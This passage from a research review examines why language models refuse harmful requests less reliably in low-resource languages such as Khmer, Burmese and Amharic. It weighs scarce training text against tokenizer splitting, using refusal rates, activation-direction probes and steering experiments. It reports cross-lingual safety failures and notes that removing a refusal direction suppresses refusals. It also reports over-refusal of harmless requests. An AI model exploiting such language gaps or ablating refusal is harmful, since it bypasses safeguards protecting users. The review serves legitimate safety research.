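This reasoning rules out the safety examples as the cause, but not the tokenizer. All the versions have the same vocabulary, and if that vocabulary split Urdu too finely for the model to learn from Urdu safety examples, the results would look much the same. Missing spaces can't be the reason, because all five low-resource languages are written with spaces between words.

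Shen and colleagues tested the effect of more text by repeating the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining in many languages. The harmful rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in the low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in the high-resource ones. They count this as support for their explanation, but the rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. If scarce text caused the gap, extra text should have narrowed it. There may have been too little extra text to show this, since it covered many languages and only part of it was in the low-resource ones.

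*All Languages Matter* (2023) found that Llama 2's chat version was less safe than Vicuna in English but safer in other languages. The paper attributes this to Llama 2's better pretraining, since the version of Vicuna it tested was built on the older Llama. But the two models were also fine-tuned very differently, so the difference may not come from pretraining.

Deng and colleagues tested SeaLLM-v2, an open model with extra pretraining and fine-tuning in Southeast Asian languages. It gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of requests in Thai, compared with 18.1% for ChatGPT. SeaLLM-v2's rates were higher in Arabic (18.7%) and Swahili (30.5%), which its developers had not targeted. The low rate in Thai could be due to Thai text, Thai safety examples or both.

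### The systematic review's account

In their August 2026 review, Lemofouet and colleagues also treat pretraining as the main bottleneck. They write that pretraining leaves safety-relevant knowledge concentrated in the languages the model knows best, and that poor benchmarks then hide the result.

Much of this rests on Shen and colleagues' experiment, so the review adds less independent support than one would expect from its 50 studies. It also cites Upadhayay and Behzadan, who found that fine-tuning a model on a new language can weaken its existing refusals even when the new data is harmless. Training on more text in a language therefore doesn't always improve safety, and the developer may have to repeat the safety training afterwards.

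Lemofouet and colleagues write that fragmented tokenization often affects morphologically rich languages (those with many word forms) and underrepresented scripts, and that it makes refusals less reliable. They cite no study for this claim, though they cite several for the role of pretraining. That could mean that fragmentation matters little, or only that few researchers have tested its effect.

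### Refusals in 23 languages

The most useful data for comparing the two explanations come from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026). They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages, grouped by the same Common Crawl cutoffs that Deng and colleagues used. They gave each model 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language, using Google Translate for the non-English versions and GPT-4o mini to judge whether each answer was a refusal.

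The average refusal rate for harmful requests fell between high-resource and low-resource languages, from 85.6% to 28.8% for Qwen, from 83.5% to 32.5% for Llama, and from 94.5% to 70.3% for Gemma. Refusals of harmless requests became more common. For Qwen, for example, they rose from 0.9% to 13.5%.

The fall between groups could come from scarce text, heavy splitting or both, but comparing languages within the low-resource group holds the amount of text roughly constant. The table lists the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmless requests refused.

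| Language | Word spaces | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | no | 29.5 / 8.4 | 40.2 / 8.0 | 54.9 / 3.8 |
| Khmer | no | 31.1 / 7.0 | 44.8 / 5.2 | 74.3 / 5.4 |
| Swahili | yes | 22.9 / 9.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 86.2 / 1.0 |
| Amharic | yes | 4.4 / 5.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 | 72.7 / 14.4 |
| Sinhala | yes | 41.4 / 11.6 | 40.9 / 4.8 | 67.0 / 5.8 |
| Yoruba | yes | 43.5 / 39.8 | 20.8 / 9.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 |

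Qwen refuses harmful requests more often in Yoruba than in any of the other five languages, but it refuses harmless ones nearly as often. The refusal rate on harmful requests can therefore be misleading on its own. Selectivity accounts for this by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests.

| Average selectivity | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese and Khmer | 22.6 | 35.9 | 60.0 |
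| Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba | 11.6 | 21.9 | 60.2 |
| Swahili and Sinhala only | 21.9 | 37.0 | 73.2 |

Burmese and Khmer have higher selectivity than the four languages with spaces when tested with Qwen and Llama, and the same selectivity with Gemma. If missing spaces seriously weakened safety, selectivity should be clearly lower in Burmese and Khmer.

Burmese and Khmer come out ahead in Qwen and Llama only because Amharic and Yoruba do very badly. Compared with Swahili and Sinhala alone, Burmese and Khmer are level in those two models and 13 points behind in Gemma. Gemma also refuses harmful requests less often in Burmese than in any of the other five languages. Missing spaces could therefore do some harm in Gemma, although Khmer is its second-best language of the six.

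The comparison also includes only six languages, which form 15 possible pairs. The average selectivity of Burmese and Khmer ranks third among these pairs in Qwen, fourth in Llama and eighth in Gemma. Even the lowest rank would occur by chance one time in 15, so the comparison couldn't have shown a statistically significant effect of missing spaces in any single model. It can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one.

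### Thai, Chinese and Japanese

Thai's harmful refusal rate is above the medium-resource group's average in all three models: 81.5% against 74.4% for Qwen, 71.3% against 69.8% for Llama, and 92.8% against 92.5% for Gemma. The differences for Llama and Gemma are tiny, but if missing spaces were a serious handicap, Thai should have been well below average.

Chinese and Japanese do worse than the group averages suggest. They have the two lowest rates in the high-resource group for both Qwen and Gemma, about five points below the average of the other eight languages. With Llama, Chinese is near average at 82.0%, but Japanese drops to 57.0%. Missing spaces probably don't explain that drop, because Korean, which has spaces, is even lower at 50.5%.

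Part of the Japanese and Korean drop may come from the judge model. Aziz and colleagues scored the same answers with two other models. With PolyGuard as the judge, Llama's harmful refusal rate rises by 38.3 points in Japanese and 45.1 in Korean, which brings both languages above 95%. With Qwen3Guard, the increases are only 8.0 and 7.0 points. The judges may differ in how they count the indirect refusals that Vij and colleagues' annotators noticed in both languages. Aziz and colleagues checked their main judge by hand only in the low-resource languages, so it isn't clear which judge is right.

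### Translation, judging and the length limit

Aziz and colleagues checked the translations by translating the requests back into English and scoring their similarity to the originals from 0 to 100. Khmer scored lowest of all for harmful requests, at 88.1. Burmese scored second-lowest among the low-resource languages, Thai scored lowest in its group, and Japanese and Chinese had the two lowest scores in theirs.

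The unsegmented scripts had the worst scores in every group, perhaps because translation software also has to work out where each word begins and ends. But the scores include errors from translating the text back into English, so they don't measure the quality of the Khmer alone. If bad translation hides the harm in a request, it accounts for some of the missing refusals in Khmer. Deng and colleagues found that replacing human translations with machine translations raised ChatGPT's average unsafe rate only from 10.2% to 11.2%, but they tested neither Khmer nor Burmese this way.

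People checked 600 answers in the six low-resource languages and agreed with the judge, GPT-4o mini, on 92.5%. Agreement was lowest in Burmese, at 88%, and highest in Swahili, at 97%. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge had wrongly counted an answer as a refusal, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower. The judge was also instructed to count nonsense as a failure to refuse. Qwen failed to refuse about 96% of requests in Amharic, but some of those answers may therefore have been useless rather than harmful.

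The comparison also depends on the judge. Qwen3Guard covers four of the six languages. Based on its verdicts, the average selectivity of Burmese and Khmer is 5 points above that of Swahili and Sinhala in Qwen, 5 points below it in Llama, and 15 points below it in Gemma.

Another problem is that the researchers stopped every answer after 128 tokens. Llama's token premium for Burmese is 11.62, so 128 tokens hold about as much content as 11 tokens of English. In Khmer, they hold about as much as 15. A short refusal would just fit, but the judge would get very little of a longer answer. This could make a harmful answer look like a refusal or an unfinished refusal look like nonsense, so the direction of the error is unknown. The tokenizer can therefore affect the measured rates in Burmese and Khmer even if it doesn't affect the model's tendency to refuse.

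The test did not include Lao. Common Crawl shares are also only a rough guide to what these models were trained on, since most developers don't publish how much text they used in each language. One language below the 0.1% limit can still have several times as much text as another.

### Token counts beside refusal rates

Missing spaces and high token counts are separate problems. Chinese has no word spaces, but Churchill and Skiena give it a token premium of only 1.30 with Llama 3. Amharic has spaces and a high token count. It therefore matters how finely tokenizers split the six low-resource languages, but no single study has counted tokens for all six.

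With Llama 3, the premium is 11.62 for Burmese and 8.50 for Khmer. *The African Language Tax* gives tokens per word with Llama 3.1 for three of the other languages: 11.9 for Amharic, 2.9 for Yoruba and 2.5 for Swahili. English takes roughly 1.2, so Amharic would take about ten times as many.

That overstates the premium, because an Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, *The African Language Tax* reports 7.4 times as many tokens per word in Amharic as in English, while Churchill and Skiena report 5.91 times as many per sentence. Reducing the Llama figure in the same proportion gives an estimated premium of about 8. The table's values for Yoruba and Swahili are also estimates, based on tokens per word without that correction.

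| Language | Token premium, Llama 3 | Harmful requests refused by Llama | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 11.62 | 40.2% | 32.2 |
| Khmer | 8.50 | 44.8% | 39.6 |
| Amharic | about 8 | 9.8% | 2.8 |
| Yoruba | about 2.4 | 20.8% | 11.0 |
| Swahili | about 2.1 | 38.6% | 37.8 |
| Sinhala | – | 40.9% | 36.1 |

Only Amharic fits the splitting view, since it has a high token count and the lowest selectivity. Llama splits Burmese more than five times as finely as Swahili, but its selectivity is only 5.6 points lower in Burmese. Yoruba takes less than a third as many tokens as Khmer, yet has much lower selectivity. Qwen also does worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in Burmese and Khmer, although Qwen3's tokenizer needs only 2.9 tokens per word for Yoruba and 2.5 for Swahili.

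A comparison between models supports the same conclusion. Gemma's selectivity is 47.4 points higher than Llama's in Swahili, even though the two tokenizers split Swahili about equally, so better pretraining, better safety training or both must account for most of that lead. They could also account for Gemma's 55.5-point lead in Amharic, which might otherwise be attributed to its better tokenizer, since the newer Gemma 4 uses only 3.0 tokens per word. In Khmer, which the Gemma 3 tokenizer cuts into far fewer tokens than Llama's does, the lead is just 29.3 points. These token counts are for later versions of Gemma than the one that Aziz and colleagues tested, so the comparison is approximate.

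The medium-resource languages give mixed results. Llama 3's premium is 3.69 for Hebrew, 2.56 for Hindi and 2.19 for Thai, but the model refuses most often in Hebrew and least often in Hindi. Qwen's results fit the splitting view better. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* reports a premium of 4.43 for Hindi with Qwen2.5, well above the 2.55 for Thai with Qwen3. Qwen refuses 66.3% of harmful prompts in Hindi and 81.5% in Thai.

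### Data size and tokenization in ordinary performance

Safety researchers have not trained models on equal amounts of Khmer and English to see whether the gap disappears. Arnett and Bergen (2024) came closer to such a test for ordinary text prediction. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, they asked why models predict text less well in agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which add a separate ending for each piece of grammar, than in fusional languages such as Russian, whose endings each combine several pieces.

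The first experiment used 1,989 small models, each trained on one language, with the same number of training tokens for every language. The agglutinative languages had higher perplexity, meaning their text was harder for the models to predict, and they needed 3.5% more tokens for the same content. But across languages, a higher token count wasn't associated with higher perplexity. Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a text uses the vocabulary, explained only a small part of the difference in perplexity.

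Arnett and Bergen then examined the Goldfish models, whose developers had scaled the amount of training text in each language by its byte premium, which is the number of bytes a text takes in that language divided by the number the same text takes in English. For a language with a byte premium of 3, the model receives three times as many bytes as it would for English, so it reads about the same amount of content. Average perplexity in these models was 143.6 for the agglutinative languages and 132.6 for the fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Arnett and Bergen conclude that most of the original gap came from unequal amounts of training content.

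Each Khmer character takes three bytes, so a developer who collects equal numbers of megabytes in Khmer and English gives the model much less content in Khmer. Khmer can therefore be even scarcer than the file sizes suggest.

The study is weaker evidence against the splitting view than it first appears. Each language had its own tokenizer, and the 3.5% difference in token counts is far smaller than Llama's premium for Burmese. The Goldfish developers also adjusted the amount of text used to train the tokenizers, so better tokenizers may have helped close the gap. Perplexity per token can also hide the harm from splitting, like the averages in the sycophancy study by Shah and colleagues. The result supports scarce text as a cause of weak language skills, but it doesn't show what happens when a shared tokenizer splits a language's text into single bytes.

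### How much a model needs to understand

Another difficulty for the scarce-text view is that models answer harmful requests in languages they supposedly understand too poorly to refuse in. Yong and colleagues found that many of GPT-4's answers in Zulu and other low-resource languages were coherent, relevant and harmful when translated back into English. They describe this as safety training failing to carry over to a language in which the model is already capable. GPT-4 misread some requests, in one case taking a hacking "script" for a theatre script, but it must have understood the requests for which it wrote usable instructions.

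Defenders of the view can reply that refusing takes more understanding than answering. A model may recognise the topic and produce related sentences without detecting that the request is harmful. Qwen's results in Amharic are consistent with this. It refuses 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it may not be distinguishing between them.

Gemma's results don't fit this view. Aziz and colleagues also tested the models in four of the six languages on Global-MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. Gemma answered 28.9% correctly in Swahili, 27.7% in Sinhala, 23.1% in Amharic and 23.0% in Yoruba, while guessing would give 25%. Llama did better in all four languages, yet Gemma's selectivity was 25 to 56 points higher than Llama's. Scores this close to guessing may partly reflect how the researchers ran the test, and answering exam questions takes more than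 noticing that a request is dangerous. Still, a model can evidently refuse fairly selectively in a language where it can answer few exam questions.

More text probably helps, since in every group comparison safety falls as text becomes scarcer. But the amount of text alone doesn't explain why Gemma refuses 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili while Qwen refuses 22.9%, unless Gemma was trained on far more Swahili. Neither developer's figures are available to check this. Aziz and colleagues reject the simplest form of the view. They argue from the models' internal activations that the models often represent harmful requests in these languages as harmful but still don't refuse them.

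## The view that models recognise harm but fail to refuse

A model's internal activations can mark a Khmer request as harmful even when the model answers it. On this view, the model still represents the meaning of the request, but the signal of harm is too weak to trigger the refusal that the model learned mainly in English. If so, a developer could strengthen or recalibrate the signal without collecting more Khmer text or replacing the tokenizer.

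Aziz and colleagues make the main case for this view, using the same models and languages as in their refusal tests. Their results are reliable for harmful requests that are clearly different from harmless ones. In later tests with harmless requests that sound harmful, the signal of harm was much less reliable in several low-resource languages.

### How researchers measure the signal

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in a request. In Qwen2.5 7B, the list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers usually take the activation at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole request.

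To find the harmfulness direction, they average the activations of many harmful requests and of many harmless ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to a length of 1:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

The harmfulness score of a new request *x* is the projection of its activation *h(x)* onto this direction:

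$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). A request with the activation (4, 2) scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, which is closer to the harmful average's score of 5.8 than to the harmless average's score of 0.8.

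AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two kinds of request perfectly.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If three harmful Khmer requests score 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5, and three harmless ones score 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the AUC is 1. But if the model refuses only when the score is above 4, it answers all six requests.

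### Lower scores in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues found a pattern much like this example. They computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23 languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the weakest low-resource cases. But for all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in the low-resource languages.

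A high AUC doesn't prove that the model uses this information, since activations can differ in ways that don't affect the answer. Aziz and colleagues tested this by changing the activations while the models were running. When they removed the direction in high-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama, so refusal in these models depends on something along this direction.

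Adding the direction made Qwen refuse more harmful requests in low-resource languages, but the addition had to be larger than in high-resource ones, as one would expect if the scores start lower. This test alone can't show that the model had recognised the harm, because a large enough addition also makes a model refuse harmless requests.

### Correcting the signal in Khmer and Burmese

Aziz and colleagues' corrective method avoids this problem by sorting the requests first. A small classifier uses the model's activations to label each request harmful or harmless. The method then adds the harmfulness direction to requests labelled harmful and removes it from the others, without changing the model's weights or tokenizer.

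One version of the classifier learns only from high-resource languages. The other also gets 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The table shows selectivity with and without the correction.

| Model and language | Uncorrected | High-resource examples only | With 32 target-language examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Khmer | 24.1 | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Burmese | 21.1 | 38.2 | 40.2 |
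| Llama 3.1 8B, Khmer | 39.6 | 21.7 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Burmese | 32.2 | 25.8 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Khmer | 68.9 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Burmese | 51.1 | 77.2 | 79.3 |

The full correction closes more than half of the gap between Qwen's selectivity in Khmer and its selectivity in English (89.1) without changing the tokens. Evidently, heavily split text still carries enough information for a much better response. The correction raises Qwen's refusals of harmful Khmer requests from 31.1% to 74.3%, but it also raises its refusals of harmless ones from 7.0% to 15.6%.

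Llama gets worse in both Khmer and Burmese when the classifier is trained only on high-resource examples, and improves when the training data includes some Khmer or Burmese. This is consistent with a shift in the scores, which would put a cut-off suited to English or French in the wrong place for Khmer.

The examples don't always have to come from the target language. With Gemma, a classifier given examples from one low-resource language did almost as well on the other five. With Llama, this worked much less well, and the classifier remained weak on Burmese when given examples from most other languages. Llama's tokenizer splits Burmese very heavily, which could explain this weakness, but Aziz and colleagues found no consistent pattern by script or language family and consider six languages too few to look for one.

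After the full correction, Qwen still fails to refuse about a quarter of harmful Khmer requests and half of the Burmese ones. Some of these failures occur because the classifier mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one. In others, the classifier is right and the method adds the direction, but the model still doesn't refuse.

| Share of remaining failures that are classifier mistakes | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
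|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer | 63% | 53% | 100% |
| Burmese (worked out from the totals) | about 29% | about 68% | about 89% |

Almost all of Gemma's failures are mistakes by the classifier. The signal for these requests is hard to find in the activations, which fits the scarce-text view at least as well as this one. In Burmese, by contrast, most of Qwen's failures remain even after the classifier has labelled the request correctly.

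Qwen's results in Amharic are the most extreme. The classifier labelled 83.6% of harmful requests correctly, but Qwen did not refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests even after the method added the direction. Qwen could be representing the harm in these requests and answering anyway, although some of its answers may be garbled, and the judge also counted garbled answers as failures to refuse.

### One direction for many languages

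The idea of a shared internal signal comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They computed a "refusal direction" in nearly the same way, but of the harmful requests, they kept only those the model was inclined to refuse. The direction from English requests controlled refusal in 13 other languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well.

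Thai and Chinese are written without word spaces, so unspaced text doesn't stop a model from forming a direction that also works in English. But both languages have plenty of web text, and the 14 languages didn't include Khmer, Lao or Burmese.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when each group is compact and far from the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba, 0.24 for Thai and 0.22 for German.

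These scores don't match the model's behaviour. Llama's groups were better separated in Yoruba than in German, but it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to unusually compact groups. A shift like the one Aziz and colleagues describe could also explain the mismatch, because two well-separated groups can both lie below the point at which the model refuses.

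Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for the point where the signal is lost in Sarvam-30B, an Indian model that reasons before it answers. They studied it in English and five Indian languages. The harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 in the middle of the model, where 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposite.

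The signal was weaker in the Indian languages, though. The average harmful and harmless activations were 37.4 apart in English and between 22 and 25 apart in the others. The change that accompanied refusal came mostly in later layers and was nearly at right angles to the harmfulness direction. A model can thus represent harm the same way in two languages and still refuse in only one.

When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harmfulness signal at every step of the answer, Sarvam-30B refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random change of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful ones. This is good evidence that the weak signal matters in this model, but the study gives no token counts, so it can't show why the signal is weaker in Tamil or Hindi than in English.

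### Results that point the other way

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports that almost none of the English signal carries over to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It compares the English direction with the direction in each of these languages, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. With translated requests, the cosine similarity was between −0.15 and 0.14 in eleven of the twelve combinations of language and model, and 0.46 for Swahili in Llama.

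The study also measures how much of the English signal each language retains:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{L}}{r_{\text{English}} \cdot r_{\text{English}}} \times 100\%$$

Here *r* is the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one, before any scaling. The share was 27.3% for Swahili in Llama and below 10% everywhere else. For Amharic in Llama it was −7.4%, so harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. But Aziz and colleagues tested the same version of Llama in Amharic and found that harmful requests usually scored higher.

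The choice of harmless text could account for much of this contradiction. Aziz and colleagues translated one set of harmless requests into every language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* takes its harmless English prompts from a safety dataset, the Amharic, Hausa and Swahili ones from general instruction collections, and the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences. In that paper, the difference between the two averages therefore reflects topic, style and length as well as harm, in ways that vary by language.

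The same problem affects the finding that translated and culturally adapted requests have nearly identical directions, with similarities of 0.95 or more. Both directions are calculated by subtracting the same harmless average, so they would look alike even if the model handled the two kinds of request somewhat differently.

A low cosine similarity can also occur with a high AUC, although a negative one can't. Suppose harmful and harmless Swahili requests differ by 1 unit along the English direction and by 10 units along another direction that reflects where the texts came from. The cosine similarity is then only about 0.1. But if scores within each group typically vary by 0.3 units along the English direction, a harmful request still scores higher than a harmless one about 99% of the time, which is an AUC of about 0.99.

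The study's main example of understanding without refusal is also doubtful. A user asks Mistral in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods, and the model appears to agree. The main text cites this as proof that the model understood the request, but the note printed with the answer records only limited understanding.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, avoided the problem of mismatched harmless text by following the method of Wang and colleagues. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik, and tested one model, Qwen2.5 14B. It complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

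Adding the English direction lowered compliance in all three languages, to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The Belarusian direction also worked in other languages, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions had little or no reliable effect, even in their own languages.

This asymmetry helps to reconcile the studies. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction had almost no similarity to the English one, as with the African languages in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Yet Qwen refused many more Bashkir requests when Ivanova added the English direction. Low similarity therefore shows only that requests in the language do little to activate the refusal mechanism, not that the mechanism is missing.

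Two details of the method may have made the Bashkir direction look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues discard harmful requests that the model isn't inclined to refuse, and if Ivanova kept this filter, few Bashkir requests would have passed it. The Bashkir signal was also most similar to the English one in layers after the one tested. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* also takes its main measurements at a single fixed layer, so it could have missed a signal in other layers.

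### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A more serious objection is that the harmless requests Aziz and colleagues used, which are ordinary instructions from a general dataset, differ from harmful requests in vocabulary and length as well as in intent. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, found that a rule based only on a request's length reaches an AUC of 0.69 on English requests of this kind. A direction could therefore separate harmful from harmless requests partly by vocabulary and length.

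Balani and Panda trained a classifier on English activations and tested it on two sets of requests in nine other languages. The easy set was similar to the one Aziz and colleagues used. The hard set came from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones in similar words. For example, a request about how to kill a computer process is harmless but contains a violent verb. On the hard set, classifying requests by length alone gave an AUC of only 0.53.

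| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy set | Qwen2.5 7B, hard set | Aya Expanse 8B, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The easy set reproduces Aziz and colleagues' finding, with near-perfect separation even in Amharic. On the hard set, the Amharic result is close to guessing. Bad machine translation probably explains part of this, since Amharic had the poorest translations of the nine. But Telugu did far worse than Vietnamese, although their translations were of similar quality.

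The objection also applies to the corrective method. Aziz and colleagues measured its selectivity with ordinary harmless requests, so the gain in Khmer doesn't show how the corrected model would treat a harmless question containing an alarming word. They also tested their classifiers on harmful requests from other collections, including the human translations by Deng and colleagues, where Gemma's best classifier averaged 93.3% accuracy across harmful and harmless requests. However, the harmless requests in that test still came from the original dataset.

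A poor result with an English classifier could mean that the information is absent, or that the model arranges it differently in Swahili than in English. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) offers evidence on this question because it used a separate classifier for each of 18 languages. The harmless requests were copies of harmful ones with only the dangerous phrase changed. In the three groups of languages with more text, which included Hindi and Swahili, the AUC was at least 0.85 in all three models tested.

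Swahili requests thus seem to carry a usable signal that an English classifier partly misses. Some of that signal may just be the dangerous words themselves, since the paired requests differed only in those words. In Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the group with the least text, even classifiers trained on the same language fell close to guessing in the later layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the harm signal is usually present but too weak to trigger refusal, and that it breaks down in the lowest-resource languages.

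None of these internal studies includes Lao, but *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gives some behavioural evidence. It examines models that can call a tool, such as a search function, and classifies the Lao answers in which they didn't call it. The four commercial models refused in all 234 of these answers. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, refused in only 22.2% and misunderstood the request or avoided the language in the other 77.8%.

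The small model's answers fit the scarce-text view better, since it often failed to understand Lao at all. The audit excludes cases where a model called the tool, so it can't show how often models act on a harmful request in Lao.

### Could splitting weaken the signal?

The corrective method works with heavily split text, so splitting can't have erased all the information about harm in Khmer and Burmese. Splitting could still be lowering the scores, if the model has only partly pieced a split word together by the last token. The correction could work whatever the cause, so its success doesn't show why the scores were low.

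Of the studies of harm and refusal described here, only Balani and Panda's compares token counts with the strength of the signal. They divided the number of tokens in each translated request by the number of words in the English original, so missing word spaces don't distort the result. For Qwen, this ratio ranged from 1.07 for Mandarin to 8.19 for Telugu. Languages with higher ratios tended to lose more AUC on the hard set, with a correlation of 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya.

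Balani and Panda also estimated the separate effects of scarce text and splitting, controlling for translation quality. The table shows partial correlations with the loss of AUC, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Factor | Qwen2.5 7B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text, ignoring token counts | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Amount of text, allowing for token counts | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Token counts, allowing for amount of text | 0.56 | 0.55 |

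When both factors are included, token counts are more strongly linked to the loss in both models. This is the most favourable internal evidence for the splitting view, but with only nine languages, neither factor's link is statistically significant. Individual languages also fit the view poorly. Qwen's tokenizer uses slightly more tokens for Hindi than for Amharic, yet the AUC falls by 0.07 in Hindi and 0.42 in Amharic. Swahili takes far fewer tokens than Telugu but loses as much.

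*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tests the same question in more languages, but for a different signal. It measures a direction associated with the model's usual character as an assistant in 30 languages, including Thai and Burmese. The direction was weaker and less similar to the English one in languages with more tokens per character.

After the researchers controlled for each language's share of web text, token counts no longer predicted how strong the direction was, but they still predicted how similar it was to the English one. Nobody has shown that the harm signal behaves the same way. If it did, scarce text would explain why the signal is weak, and splitting text into more tokens might help explain why its direction differs somewhat from the English one.

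In these studies, the harm signal fails worst in languages with word spaces, such as Amharic, Zulu and Bashkir. A direct test for Khmer would split the same request into tokens in two different ways and compare the harmfulness scores from the same model, but none of these studies did this.

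## Does behaviour change when only the tokens change?

If heavy splitting weakens safety, changing only the tokens of a Khmer request should change how a model responds, but if scarce training text is the whole cause, a better split should make little difference. Experiments of this kind have found that changing the tokens affects general ability, by amounts that vary widely between languages. None of them tests whether a model refuses harmful requests in Thai, Lao, Khmer or Burmese.

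### The same text, split differently

A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. With the seven merges in the earlier table, ភាសា ("language") is normally a single token. The same vocabulary allows 101 splits of the word, the finest being 12 single bytes. A researcher can give a finished model any of these splits without changing the text.

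*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on 20 sets of English test questions, changing only how the text was split into tokens. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance with randomly chosen splits and 90.8% with every character as a separate token. The other two models lost more, and finer splits generally reduced performance more than coarser ones.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages, including Thai, Chinese and Japanese, but not Lao, Khmer or Burmese. The six tasks cover school mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, reading comprehension, finding an answer in a passage, and choosing how a text continues. The table shows how much of its normal score each model lost.

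| Model | Study | Languages | Loss, random splits | Loss, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Zheng and colleagues | English | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zheng and colleagues | English | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Zheng and colleagues | English | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 27 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 27 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
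| Gemma 3 12B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 27 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and its loss is about twice as large across the 27 languages as in English. This ratio is approximate because the studies used different questions and drew their random splits somewhat differently.

A random split usually has more tokens than the normal one, so the drop in score could come from the extra length. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions in 24 languages, using splits with different token boundaries but almost the normal number of tokens. With splits up to 5% longer than normal, the score fell by 0.1 points in English, 0.2 in Chinese, 4.4 in Hindi, 5.3 in Arabic and 7.8 in Hungarian. Moving the boundaries can therefore lower scores even when the token count hardly changes, and the effect is much larger in some languages than in others.

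Ghosh and Jyothi's figures suggest that less than half of the loss remains in this test, although they write that most of it does. Scores fall by about 2.8 points on average across the 24 languages. The scores match those of Qwen3 8B, which lost 6.5 points on the same task with ordinary random splits. This difference doesn't prove that length caused the rest of the loss, because a split of nearly normal length also tends to share more tokens with the normal one.

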